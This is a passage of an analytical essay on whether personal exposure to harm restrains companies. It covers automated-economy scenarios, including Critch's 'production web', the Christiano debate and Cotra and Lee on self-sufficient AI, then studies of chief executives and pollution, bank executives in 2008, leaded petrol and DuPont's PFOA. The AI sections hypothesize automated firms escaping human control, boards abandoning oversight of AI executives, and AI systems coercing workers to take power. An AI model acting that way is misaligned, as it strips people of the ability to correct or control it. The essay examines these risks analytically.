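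The firms still need somebody to buy their products. In the model, fully automated firms depend on spending from outside their own workforce and on whatever their former workers can still afford. The outside buyers might be rich. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas found that owners' spending on the firms' goods removes the problem only if it amounts to at least *d*/(*w* − *c*) of their profits. With AI at $20,000 that share is 120%, which is impossible. At $10,000 it is 90%, which is possible but more than most rich people would spend. A company could therefore do without most of its customers if the remaining few spent enough, but a grocer could hardly do this because a few rich families won't buy as much food as a whole town.

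The model covers one industry over one period. If dismissed workers find better-paid jobs, the result reverses and firms automate too slowly. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider that unlikely, since workers in past waves of layoffs suffered large and lasting losses of earnings. They cite the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the roles unnecessary. One company's cuts cannot show that the trap exists, because its distinctive sign would be profits falling across an industry during mass layoffs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that displacement is not yet large or fast enough for this to appear.

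### Companies that sell only to each other

The outside buyers need not be people. In 2016, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described an economy without human buyers in *Ascended Economy?*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He began with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants technology to improve human life, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its shareholders want a comfortable retirement. At the end of the supply chain, a mother buys a car to take her child to soccer practice.

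The company then replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with business software. Each change makes it more profitable. Next, an investment fund run by an algorithm buys the company, which now makes batteries for trucks that carry raw materials. Everybody who wanted something other than growth has gone. If the same thing happened everywhere, economic statistics would look excellent while automated banks lent to automated companies, which would open mines, lay roads and build factories to supply one another.

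Alexander's simplest closed loop has two companies, one that turns steel into mining robots and one that uses mining robots to produce steel. Each will accept money or enough of the other's product, so they can keep trading even if nobody else wants steel or robots. This works only if the robots produce more steel than they consume. Suppose a robot takes 10 tonnes of steel to build and produces 15 tonnes before it wears out. A hundred robots then yield enough steel for 150 more, and after ten generations there are nearly 5,800. If each robot produced only 8 tonnes, the stock would shrink and the companies would need outside money to continue. A real loop would also have to provide its own energy, chips, spare parts and transport. Alexander said he did not know whether anything so complicated could sustain itself, but that one such loop would be enough.

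He nevertheless expected loops to form only by accident. He reasoned that the earliest companies had to sell to people, because nobody else existed to buy. Later companies could sell to those companies, and so on, so every company exists, directly or indirectly, to satisfy a human want. A rich person could pay to set up a loop, but would have no obvious reason to. He also suspected, with less confidence, that people would remain the ultimate shareholders, since somebody had to put up the original money, however many funds own other funds.

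He was thinking of accidents caused by long supply chains. If a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from any human buyer, and each layer serves the next slightly wrongly, the mine may end up doing something no person wants. His example was a proposal to float platforms halfway between New York and London so that traders could exploit the time signals take to cross the ocean. It is hard to name a human need this would serve. But the platforms would still have made money for somebody, so the example shows waste more clearly than it shows companies escaping from their owners.

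Alexander relies on the history of where companies came from, but a company's founding purpose does not oblige it to keep its first customers. The battery maker in his own story starts by supplying car buyers and ends up supplying freight trucks. A loop of companies selling to one another could form without anyone wanting it if enough companies, one by one, found that other companies were better customers than people.

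The first reader to comment on the essay objected that software could replace managers and investors but not seven billion consumers. Even if AI made nearly all of them economically obsolete, he argued, a few million people would still own the first AI systems and be extraordinarily rich, and the economy could change only as fast as people put AI in charge of it. This is a good reason to doubt that human demand would vanish, but a company that needed only a few million rich customers would have no commercial reason to protect the billions who own nothing.

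Alexander argued that a company's duty to its shareholders might not protect people any better than its need for customers does. In his example, an automated company told to maximize shareholder value might destroy South America for a profit, killing many of its shareholders, because its instructions covered the value of the shares but not the survival of their owners. It might even accept the death of humanity, provided other automated companies took over as investors. A human board would never read the instruction that way, partly because its members want to live. This could happen only if the software followed its instructions literally and were powerful enough to act on them. Alexander himself doubted that the future would look like this, since he expected superintelligence to arrive before a whole economy could form around lesser systems.

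### The production web

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, credited Alexander's idea and added the missing explanation of why companies would drift into a loop without anybody choosing one. In his story, software firms sell a management assistant so good that managers can hand it most of their work. Companies that refuse it fall behind. The most automated companies make deals faster and increasingly trade with each other. Firms in materials, construction, property and utilities join up with factories that can build almost anything, until together they form a "production web" that can run without outside input.

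People benefit for a long time. Companies in the web sell them many goods at very low prices and dismiss their workers with generous retirement packages. They switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Courts cannot help much either, because under competition law they mainly consider whether consumers get a good deal, and consumers do. By the time people realize that the companies no longer serve them, the factories are well defended and people depend on them too much to shut them down. The companies then no longer need to please anybody, and they gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, including farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air.

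Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with automated banks in place of digital currencies, and it ends the same way each time. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which will get there even if one member wanders off or a different person takes the lead. Similarly, persuading one company to keep its human managers would not change where competition takes the rest. In a faster version, automated organizations build free homes for people and give away cars and yachts to head off opposition. Every version has customers until very late, and their satisfaction delays any objection they might have made.

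Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the post's comments that the story never explains why the owners lose control. He argued that a company whose AI did what its shareholders wanted would also automate fully, join the web and produce as efficiently as any rival. It would then spend the proceeds on what they wanted, including food and air. If its business threatened the oxygen supply, its AI chief executive would surely tell the board. He thought the story implicitly assumed that AI systems do not do what their owners want, and that this was the real danger.

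He also argued that companies could look after people without being driven out by ruthless competitors, because it would cost them little. Suppose most investors reinvest 99% of their income, and one reinvests 95% and spends the rest on human welfare. Christiano estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, the generous investor's share of it would have fallen by only about half, leaving her about 5,000 times richer than when she started. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the saving rate, her share falls by closer to a third, which strengthens his argument.

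Critch answered that AI systems could serve their owners well but still fall slightly short, and that these small shortfalls compound. For example, 0.9999 multiplied by itself 10,000 times gives about 0.37, and a million times gives almost zero. In his account, a company's board at first meets its AI chief executive regularly to correct it. Then rivals drop such meetings to move faster, and the board drops them too, although the AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would prefer that all of them kept the meetings, but nobody negotiates such a deal, and competition law might hinder one.

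The arithmetic assumes that errors multiply and nobody corrects them, so much depends on whether the boards would permanently give up their meetings. Christiano also asked why the production parts of rival companies would cooperate better than their owners could. An American manufacturer that freely shared its methods with Chinese competitors would lose business. Critch replied that people who wanted influence would often copy or invest in the most ruthless firms, but he did not convincingly explain why those firms would be ahead to begin with. A later reviewer, who admired the post, thought it also exaggerated how quickly companies adopt the most efficient method, since large ones can stay inefficient for years and customers may rebel.

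Christiano made the stronger argument about competition on its own, but his answer relies entirely on shareholders. People who own no shares would depend on the shareholders' generosity or on taxes. Both men also give customers almost no role in restraining companies. In Critch's story, customers are content until it is too late, and in Christiano's reply, the company protects people because its owners want it to.

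### How far machines are from doing without people

A closed loop that employed people would not be fully closed, because its workers would need pay they could use and someone to sell them food. Companies can do without people only when machines can do all the work, including mining, repairs and making more machines. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposed this as a clearer milestone than artificial general intelligence. She defined it as a population of AI systems that could survive and grow indefinitely without humans, and thought it plausible within five to ten years.

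In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debated when AI would become self-sufficient. Cotra works at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Timothy B. Lee is a journalist who has reported on robots and self-driving cars. She thought self-sufficient AI was more likely than not within ten years. He gave it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, with a median estimate of fifty years and a 10–20% chance that it would never happen.

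Much of their disagreement was about robots. Factories already turn out thousands of humanoid robots, but these are not yet very useful. Cotra thinks their main weakness is software, which is improving quickly. Lee thinks the bodies are also far behind, because human hands have exceptional touch and a human body can work for decades, while a robot that needs a new elbow motor every week is not worth buying. He had watched small delivery robots work well on pavements six years earlier, and they still aren't everywhere. Even with a good humanoid prototype, he would expect it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce hundreds of millions of cheap, durable copies.

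Lee also doubted that AI systems would know enough. He thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because much of the necessary knowledge exists only in the heads of people who run particular machines. Cotra replied that companies will train AI on that knowledge, since chip factories cannot keep up with demand and automating them would be profitable. She also expects future systems to learn unfamiliar tasks by reading and trial and error. Her argument is strongest for valuable work such as chipmaking and weaker for the thousands of minor trades that chipmaking depends on. Automating the last few tasks in those trades would make less money, and she is counting on general-purpose robots to do them.

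Lee expects companies to automate 95–99% of many jobs and hire people for the rest, such as carrying parts to a machine or climbing a pole to replace a cable. Companies would then depend on people for a long time, but on fewer and fewer of them. Cotra guessed that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, and Lee did not dispute it. That is about 1% of humanity or less. Those workers would have great leverage if they acted together, and companies would have reason to feed them and anyone whose welfare they insisted on. Companies' need for labour would give them no reason to feed anyone else.

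Cotra thinks it plausible that the number of people AI production needs could fall to thousands well before AI systems are fully self-sufficient, with those systems directing unskilled workers through cameras and earpieces. Lee thought this arrangement would still take tens of millions of people, because sites such as a mine in Chile need workers who are there in person. Cotra worries that if AI systems ever tried to take power, they could coerce or bribe a few thousand people much more easily than millions. She wants researchers to map every step of AI production and track how many people it still needs.

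## Statistical studies of firms whose leaders live with the harm

If shared fate restrains companies, plants should be cleaner when the people in charge live nearby. Researchers can test this because US law requires many factories to report each year how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures in its Toxics Release Inventory, which most research on the question uses.

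### Plants with distant headquarters

*Do facilities with distant headquarters pollute more?* (Grant, Jones and Trautner, 2004) compared US chemical plants that had headquarters in another state with all other chemical plants. In an earlier version, printed in the EPA workshop volume *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004), Don Grant studied 1,859 plants in the year 2000 and weighted each pound of chemical by its toxicity. Plants with out-of-state headquarters released an average of 4.2 million weighted pounds of the chemicals on the EPA's original list, about 25% more than other plants. For the longer list in force by 2000, they released 57% more.

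These plants also had more than twice as many toxic chemicals on site. When Grant compared plants with similar stocks of chemicals, and allowed for size and type of product, he found no reliable difference in emissions.

With that adjustment, the comparison shows only whether distant managers are more careless with the same quantity of chemicals. Grant noted that firms may feel freer to handle large quantities of dangerous chemicals from a safe distance. If so, owners protect their own neighbours by keeping the chemicals elsewhere, and comparing plants with equal stocks hides this. But a company might also build its largest plant in another state because land is cheap there, so the unadjusted gap of 25–57% may overstate the effect of distance. State lines are also a crude measure, since a plant just over the border counts as distant and one at the far end of a large state like Texas does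 not.

Grant also found that the local community made a difference. In a county with no voluntary associations, plants with distant headquarters released about 20% more than similar plants. With ten associations they released about 8% less, and with fifty about 24% less. Churches and informal meeting places such as cafes and barber shops had similar effects. The distant headquarters were all out of state, so the owners' exposure cannot explain the difference between counties. Local people may have put pressure on the plants or won their managers' loyalty. Grant acknowledged that dirty plants may instead avoid places where people are organized.

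### The chief executive's home town

Companies change their chief executives more often than they move their headquarters, which allows a better test. Li, Xu and Zhu, in *CEO Hometown Preference in Corporate Environmental Policies*, compared plants of the same company in the same year and found about 30% less pollution at those near the chief executive's home town. A 2022 draft, *CEO Hometown Favoritism in Corporate Environmental Policies*, put the gap at 20% for plants in the chief executive's home state. It covered 485 companies, 680 chief executives and 6,120 plants between 1992 and 2019. The home-state plants polluted less because they generated less waste and recycled more of it, not because they produced less.

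The draft also followed plants through a change of chief executive. Plants in the departing chief's home state later released 51% more than similar plants in the same company, and plants in the new chief's home state released 44% less. This makes it less likely that home towns were simply cleaner to begin with. A company might still hire a local chief because it already plans to clean up a plant there, but it is very unlikely to replace a chief in order to pollute more in his home state.

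The size of the effect is less certain. Nielsen, who discussed the draft at a conference, criticized how it handled plants that reported no emissions. Li and colleagues used a more suitable method in the published paper's appendix. There, plants that were a small part of their company cut emissions by about 34% after gaining a home-town chief. Similar plants that lost one increased emissions by about 19%, though that increase could have been due to chance.

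An AI chief executive would have no home town. If attachment to a place explains these results, replacing a human chief executive with software would end whatever protection he gave his home town, just as his retirement does.

Being attached to a place is different from having a personal stake in it, though. Most chief executives left their home towns long ago and now live near headquarters. Li and colleagues found that plants in the headquarters state released more toxic chemicals than the company's other plants, the opposite of what we would expect if chief executives were protecting their own health. The 2022 draft of the paper had found no significant difference.

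Li and colleagues attributed this partly to crowding. A typical plant near headquarters had ten other polluting plants within 20 miles, while one near the chief's home town had four. Where there were no other plants nearby, emissions were lower in both places. A chief whose plant is one of eleven can do little to improve the local air by cleaning it up, so he has little selfish reason to. He would also get less credit for trying, so a concern for reputation would explain the result equally well.

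Andrikogiannopoulou, Ventouri and Yonker (2025), in *Not in my backyard*, also found that emissions fell at plants near the chief executive's birthplace compared with plants farther away. The effect was strongest in heavily polluted areas. This is hard to reconcile with the crowding result, although a heavily polluted area may contain only one very dirty plant.

Both groups found that a chief's attachment had less effect when he had more of his own money at stake. Andrikogiannopoulou and colleagues saw larger reductions where the chief's pay depended less on performance. In the 2022 draft, the home-town effect shrank as the chief owned more of the company. The stake formula predicts this, because a chief with more shares pays more of the cost of protecting his birthplace himself and leaves less of it to others. At companies whose rules did most to shield managers from shareholders, plants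 in the chief's home state released about 45% less than the company's other plants. At the rest, the gap was about 6% and could have been due to chance.

Not everyone agrees that shareholders lose. *Local boy does good* (Lei, Petmezas and colleagues, 2025) linked "home CEOs" to higher company value and lower carbon emissions. The carbon result is odd if these chiefs are protecting their neighbours, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is released. Concern for their reputation, general decency or better management would explain it more easily.

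### Family control

A family that controls a company often has its name on the building and expects its children to inherit the business. In *Socioemotional Wealth and Corporate Responses to Institutional Pressures*, Berrone, Cruz and colleagues (2010) argued that family-controlled firms pollute less than others mainly because the families want to protect their "socioemotional wealth", meaning the status, relationships and continuity they get from the company apart from money.

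This could be a form of stake, since a family that expects to stay for generations will suffer from slow damage that a hired manager would leave behind. But Berrone's co-author Luis Gomez-Mejia emphasizes visibility in Ruvinsky's *Unsoiled Reputations*, an article about the research. He thinks responsibility becomes personal when outsiders can see who made a decision, and that anonymity lets people hide. If he is right, a family living on the other side of the country would behave just as well, provided everyone knew its name.

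Later work that Berrone co-wrote supports the emphasis on reputation. According to IESE Insight's *Social responsibility in family firms*, family firms are less likely than others to adopt social practices that benefit people inside the company, such as employees. A family that cared more about the people around it would presumably treat its staff better too. Concern for reputation could explain the difference, because staff have less power than the local newspaper to embarrass the family.

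Family firms may also differ from others in size, age and industry, and a family that cares about its town may be more likely to keep its company than to sell it. The home-town research can remove such differences by comparing two plants with the same owner, but a comparison between family firms and other firms cannot.

### Less harm, or the same harm elsewhere

Suppose a company has ten plants that each release 100,000 pounds of chemicals a year, and the chief executive cuts releases at the plant in her home town to 70,000 pounds. If the other plants don't change, the company's total falls from 1,000,000 pounds to 970,000. If she shifts the 30,000 pounds to the other nine, the total stays at 1,000,000. The home-town plant looks about 30% cleaner than the others in both cases, so the gap between plants cannot show whether anyone besides her old neighbours is better off.

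Li and colleagues tested whether companies were moving pollution out of their chief's home town. They compared two groups of plants far from any chief's home town: those whose company had another plant in its chief's home town, and those whose company did not. If companies were moving pollution, the first group should have been dirtier, but they found no difference. Andrikogiannopoulou and colleagues also found no sign that companies moved pollution between sites.

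The reduction therefore seems real, but it is small for the company as a whole. In the 2022 draft, about 9% of plants were in the chief's home state. If all plants were the same size, a 30% cut at those plants would reduce the company's total by less than 3%, because the other 91% would not benefit from the chief's attachment to his home state.

The draft also compared whole companies and found that those headquartered in the chief executive's home state released less in total. It reports the gap as 5.6%, but this is a percentage of the average logarithm of releases. In pounds, the gap is closer to half. Loyalty to the home state is unlikely to explain a gap that large, because the draft estimates that even a company with every plant in that state would release only 20% less. Most of the difference probably comes from the kinds of companies that hire local chief executives.

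Companies can also move harm when they decide where to build. *Downwind and out* (2021) found that US coal power plants tended to be in places where less of their home county and state lay downwind. Plants need water and rivers often form borders, which helps explain why so many plants are near borders, but not why they are on the upwind side. For the vast majority of plants, nearly all the pollution had left the county within six hours of release, and 50–75% of it had usually left the state within twelve. Local residents get the jobs and tax revenue, while people in the next state breathe most of the smoke.

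Trade allows companies to move harm much further away. Li and Zhou (2014), in *Offshoring Production or Offshoring Pollution?*, matched US companies' import records to emissions from their American plants. When the share of a company's imports that came from low-wage countries rose by 10 percentage points, its US plants released 5.8% less toxic pollution. Those imports were also more polluting to make than goods from elsewhere. A chief executive could therefore see cleaner air around the company's American plants while people living near its foreign suppliers were exposed to more pollution. Changes in what Americans buy, or competition from cheap imports, might explain part of the link.

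Ben-David, Kleimeier and colleagues found a more mixed result for carbon dioxide. Strict environmental rules at home led multinational companies to emit less worldwide, but also to move some of their remaining emissions to countries with weaker rules. Because law caused these changes, they are weak evidence of whether a leader's own exposure would do the same.

### Why reputation and the law leave the same pattern

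Companies may pollute less near their leaders' homes because the leaders fear for their health, because they dislike being blamed by people they know, or because local officials can punish them. All three motives would lead to cleaner plants near home, but the effect of other changes on pollution would depend on the motive. The table gives the expected effects.

| Change | Fear for health | Fear of blame | Fear of the law |
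|---|---|---|---|
| The public can see how much a plant releases | Little change | Falls | Falls if officials act on it |
| Neighbours organize, while the owner lives far away | No change | Falls | Falls if they lobby officials |
| The parent company puts subsidiaries between itself and the plant | No change | Rises | Rises |

Doshi, Dowell and Toffel studied the first change, using the EPA's decision to add chemicals to the list that companies had to report. Plants near their headquarters improved more than plants farther away. Leaders who feared only for their health would have had less reason to respond to publicity, although some may have learned from the new reports how much their own plants released. Headquarters staff may also find it easier to supervise a nearby plant. Grant's counties with many associations, where emissions were lower, are an example of the second change.

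Evidence on subsidiaries also suggests that leaders respond more to blame and the law than to fear for their own health. In US company law, a parent is not normally responsible for what its subsidiary does. According to the Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries*, each extra layer of companies between parent and plant was associated with 39% more toxic emissions. Lee, who also studied how a plant's position in the corporate hierarchy affects its pollution, found that its geographic position did not seem to matter in itself. Groups with many layers may be in dirtier businesses, so hiding may not explain the whole 39%. But a subsidiary's fumes are as poisonous as its parent's, so if leaders mainly feared for their health, legal structure would not affect where they put the pollution.

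Local politics could also hide a real effect of executives' personal stake. A company is often a large employer in its headquarters state, so officials there may be reluctant to punish it. Their leniency might allow enough extra pollution to cancel out the cuts executives made to protect their own families. Researchers would then find no difference in pollution around headquarters.

If blame and the law account for most of the restraint, replacing staff with AI would weaken it less than the home-town result alone suggests. A family could still be ashamed of what its automated company did, and a court could still fine the company. The restraint would be weaker if owners could blame the software, as a parent company can now blame a subsidiary.

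### Bankers who lost their own money

Pollution rarely does executives much personal harm, but the 2008 financial crisis hurt many bank chiefs because they held large amounts of their own banks' shares. If a personal stake made them careful, the banks whose chiefs had the most to lose should have done better in the crisis.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011), in *Bank CEO incentives and the credit crisis*, compared banks by how closely their chief executives' pay and shareholdings aligned them with shareholders before the crisis. They found no evidence that banks with better-aligned chief executives performed better, and some evidence that they performed worse. A 2009 version reports that these banks had worse share returns and returns on equity. Banks that paid their chief executives more in stock options or cash bonuses did not perform worse. The chief executives did not sell shares ahead of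 the crisis and lost a great deal of money.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz concluded that incentives could not be blamed for the crisis, since chiefs who saw it coming would presumably have sold their shares. Their reasoning weakens the case for shared fate, because a stake cannot deter someone from a danger he does not believe in. Owning shares also does not give a chief a stake in the whole harm. Shareholders keep the profits when a gamble succeeds, while lenders, taxpayers and people who lose their jobs bear much of the loss when it fails. A chief with more shares therefore has more to gain from the gamble.

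Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, questioned how much the bankers had really lost. They added up what the top five executives at each of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two investment banks that collapsed in 2008, had taken out since 2000. The executives lost heavily on the shares they still held, but they had already sold large amounts of stock and received large bonuses, which nobody took back after the collapse.

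For example, an executive might own $100m of his bank's shares. A cautious strategy would pay him $5m a year in bonuses and share sales for eight years and leave him with $100m of shares, for a total of $140m. A reckless strategy would pay him $20m a year for eight years, after which the bank would collapse and his shares would be worthless. He would have $160m. Even if he knew exactly when the bank would collapse, he would be $20m better off with the reckless strategy.

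Bhagat and Bolton (2011) treat the two accounts as rival explanations of the crisis. Bebchuk and colleagues argued for taking seriously the possibility that the executives took risks because of their pay, but they did not prove it. Their evidence covers two banks, chosen because they failed, so it cannot show whether executives who cashed out less ran safer banks. Fahlenbrach and Stulz compared many banks, but the losses they recorded do not show what the chief executives had gained beforehand. Neither paper gives any sign that chief executives were more careful when they had a fortune invested in their own bank.

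### From pollution to harm that reaches everyone

The pollution studies all compare leaders who are exposed to the harm with leaders who are not. That comparison is impossible for a disaster that would kill everyone, because every chief executive would be exposed. Moving harm to another town has done the most to weaken shared fate in the data on power plants and imports, but companies could not move a disaster like this. A chief executive who spends money to protect the town where he was born might spend far more to save his own life.

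There are also reasons to expect less restraint. Chief executives seem to protect their home towns out of affection for the place or concern for what people there think of them, and they changed little at their other plants. Blame and the law seem to explain much of the pattern, but they work only if someone survives to impose them.

Ordinary pollution is also easier to control because it happens every year, so a plant's chief can see the damage and correct it. Wang, Gonzalez and Sila (2024) found in *Actions after Experiences* that US chief executives who had been exposed to unusual climate trends were more likely to cut their companies' carbon emissions. Climate change gives people such warnings, but an extinction would happen only once, and no chief would survive to learn from it. The bankers had no recent experience of a system-wide collapse, which is rare, and did not get out in time.

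Even an effect as large as the home-town result would give poor protection against extinction. A 30% cut in toxic emissions means fewer sick people, but the same cut in a 10% risk of killing everyone would still leave a 7% risk.

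## Case histories of companies that harmed people close to them

Archives, lawsuits and official letters from five cases show some of what particular managers knew and why they stopped, which averages over thousands of plants leave out. In most of these cases, managers who learned that they were harming their own families, neighbours or customers carried on, often for decades, and the pressure to stop came from outside the company.

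### Leaded petrol

Almost nobody in an industrial country could avoid the exhaust from leaded petrol, which makes it one of the closest historical parallels to a harm that reaches everyone. In 1921, Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, discovered that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, a fault in which fuel burns unevenly and wastes power. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Corporation in 1924 to sell the additive.

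Lead was already a well-known poison, and in early 1923 Midgley had to stop work to recover from lead poisoning. In October 1924, workers who made the additive at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey fell ill. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a review of the research, reports that 80% of the affected workers had convulsions and five died. At a press conference days later, Midgley washed his hands in the additive and breathed its vapour for a minute. He told reporters that he could do this every day without harm.

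Midgley had about as strong a personal stake as anyone could, but it did not turn him against the product. He may have thought the danger was limited to factories. The concentrated additive could kill a worker within days, and the companies could not run a plant that killed its crew, so they improved ventilation and enclosed the equipment. The petrol sold to drivers contained only about one part of additive in a thousand.

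The US Surgeon General called a conference in May 1925, and Ethyl suspended sales of leaded petrol. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard physician and expert on industrial poisons, was among those who warned that the exhaust would slowly harm the public. A government committee then compared men who worked with leaded petrol to men who didn't, found no clear sign of poisoning, and in January 1926 advised against a ban. Sales resumed, and for the next four decades the industry paid for most of the research on whether its product was safe.

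McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated how much IQ Americans had lost to lead. They used blood tests from national surveys of 11,616 children between 1976 and 2016. No national tests exist for earlier years, so they used sales of leaded petrol to predict children's blood lead back to 1940. They then applied published estimates of how much IQ a child loses at each level of lead. They found that Americans alive in 2015 had lost about 824 million IQ points, or 2.6 each on average, and that people born between 1966 and 1970 had lost an average of 5.9 each.

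Much of this total depends on predicted blood lead levels for people born before testing began. Some of the lead came from paint and pipes, though McFarland and colleagues treat petrol as the main source from the 1940s to the late 1980s. Duke Today's *20th Century Lead Exposure Damaged American Mental Health* (2024) describes the same researchers' later estimate of the effect on mental illness.

Ethyl's executives could not keep their own children from being exposed to lead. The review *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* reports that 99.8% of young American children tested in 1976–1980 had more than 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, the level at which World Health Organization guidelines now call for action. But two people picked at random differ by about 17 IQ points, so no parent could have noticed that a child had lost five. Only a comparison of many children could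 reveal the harm, and few people had a reason to pay for one.

Ethyl's patents gave it control of the American supply of the additive until the late 1940s, so the excuse that a rival would have sold it anyway was weak. In the earlier formula, *r*, the fraction of the danger that refusing would remove, was close to one. More likely, executives sold the additive because they believed small amounts of lead were harmless, as scientists on the industry's payroll encouraged them to believe. Like the bankers who kept their shares until the crash, they had a stake in avoiding the harm but didn't see the danger.

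Leaded petrol began to disappear in the United States when carmakers adopted catalytic converters, which lead ruins. They chose converters to cut other exhaust pollutants, as the Clean Air Act of 1970 required. General Motors fitted them to its 1975 models, so those cars needed unleaded fuel. The EPA separately ordered refiners to reduce lead to protect health, and a full ban for road vehicles took effect in 1996.

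Other governments banned leaded petrol, sometimes quickly. *Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy* describes how Shanghai began phasing it out in 1997, after local doctors had shown that lead was harming children. The share of the city's children with more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood fell from 57.8% that year to 25.7% in 1998.

### PFOA in a company town

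Water pollution from DuPont's Washington Works plant affected one small area on the Ohio River in West Virginia. The plant made Teflon with a chemical called PFOA, and between 1951 and 2003 it released more than 1.7 million pounds of PFOA into the river, the air and landfills. Shapira and Zingales's *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (2026) uses thousands of internal documents disclosed in lawsuits to reconstruct what DuPont's managers knew.

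DuPont's chief toxicologist found in the early 1960s that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. By the end of the 1970s, the company also knew that the chemical built up in the human body and did not break down. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, reported eye defects in the young of exposed rats. DuPont then monitored seven pregnant workers, and two of their babies had eye and nostril defects. The company moved women out of the PFOA unit but did not tell the authorities or the town.

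In 1984 DuPont had employees quietly collect tap water from their own homes, public fountains and other places nearby. The samples contained PFOA, and in May the heads of nine business units met at headquarters in Wilmington, Delaware, some 300 miles from the plant. They could stop using the chemical, keep using it but incinerate the waste, or carry on as before. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop. They carried on as before, and DuPont later more than doubled production.

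Plant staff and their families shared the danger, while the people who made the decision lived elsewhere. This fits the finding that chief executives' attachment to a place lowers pollution there, but it also shows how little the local staff's own exposure influenced the decision. DuPont set strict exposure limits for its employees at work, whose labour it needed and whose health it was already monitoring. Shapira and Zingales found no similar discussion of safe levels for the community in the memo on the meeting. Workers were therefore protected at the plant but still exposed through their tap water at home.

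The documents do not prove that executives knowingly chose to harm anyone. The memo recorded a consensus that long exposure to low levels of PFOA was not a health hazard, although it left out important evidence. DuPont's own community guideline was one part per billion, close to the lowest level it could detect, but the company later raised it to 150 parts per billion. In 1991, when its scientists asked for money to study PFOA's effects further, executives decided to wait until somebody sued.

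#### Whether polluting paid

Shapira and Zingales calculated what the choices were worth in 1984 money:

- **Profit from using PFOA.** DuPont's managers thought that giving it up would put $100–200m a year at risk. Shapira and Zingales valued this stream of profit, through 2013, at about $1.1bn.
- **Harm to health.** They counted only 70,000 people in the six nearest water districts and only six diseases that a scientific panel later linked to the chemical. The cost came to $369m.
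- **The incinerator.** It would have cost $1m to build and $1m a year to run, worth $18.8m in total.
- **Penalties.** DuPont eventually paid just over $1.1bn in fines and settlements, but most of the money was due in 2005 and 2017. At the 9.8% interest rate of 1984, the payments were worth only about $100m when the executives met.

For society, spending $18.8m to prevent much of $369m in harm was an obvious bargain. For DuPont's shareholders it depended on π, the chance that somebody would catch the company and make it pay. The incinerator was worth buying only if

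π × $100m > $19m

so DuPont had a financial reason to keep polluting if it put the chance below 19%. The figure is a little high. The $18.8m is close to the cost of running the incinerator for ever, and running it only until 2013 would have cost about $15m, which lowers the threshold to around 15%.

Shapira and Zingales argue that executives must have thought the chance of being caught was lower still, because DuPont was caught only through a series of unlikely events. Robert Bilott, a lawyer whose firm usually defended chemical companies, took the case through a family connection. Managers had written candid emails without realizing that the company's servers kept them. A West Virginia court had just allowed people to sue for the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. Bilott's team then spent settlement money on an enormous health study instead of simply distributing it. If each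 of these four events had an independent 50% chance, all four would happen about 6% of the time.

That 6% is the chance of exposure by one route, and there may have been others. Five separate routes with the same odds would give a 28% chance of exposure. Better evidence comes from 1991, when the EPA offered companies a partial amnesty for risks they had failed to report. It received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined. Chemical companies had been hiding many risks and expected not to be caught.

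Spread over 70,000 people, $369m of harm is about $5,300 each. By this rough estimate, and leaving aside penalties, a selfish resident who knew the figures would have wanted DuPont to install the incinerator unless she owned more than about 0.03% of the company. She would have wanted it to stop making Teflon altogether only if she owned less than about 0.0005%. If the executives had lived in the town and believed the figures, fear for their own health might well have led them to install the incinerator, but probably not to stop making Teflon.

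#### Who stopped it

Scores of DuPont's scientists, lawyers and managers knew about the chemical. Some objected internally, and one of the lawyers complained in an email that the company preferred to "save some money". None of these objections stopped production. Many employees would have had to refuse at once to do that, as at the chokepoint in Mohseni's bargaining model, and each had a good salary to lose.

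The community's reliance on DuPont worked mainly in the company's favour. DuPont was the area's dominant employer, and the local newspapers depended on its advertising. Its plant was contaminating residents' water, but people who feared for their wages defended it. When a farming family called the Tennants sued because their cattle had died after drinking from a creek near a DuPont landfill, other diners left restaurants when the family came in. A man telephoned the home of a teacher behind a later lawsuit to ask who would support his family if he lost his job.

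The Tennants' lawsuit exposed the chemical, PFOA, and a class action over drinking water produced the health study. When 3M stopped supplying PFOA in the early 2000s, DuPont started making its own. It gave up PFOA by 2013, after the scientific panel had reported. When the national press paid attention in 2003, 19 of the 29 directors from 1984 had died or retired. Shapira and Zingales found no sign that reporters blamed the other ten.

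### DuPont and the ozone layer

Richard Heckert, DuPont's chief executive from 1986 to 1989, earned a reputation for protecting the environment because the company gave up CFCs while he was in charge. These gases cooled refrigerators and drove aerosol sprays, but they were destroying the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Midgley had helped invent them too, in 1928, according to a timeline by Bass Connections, a research programme at Duke University. DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make them.

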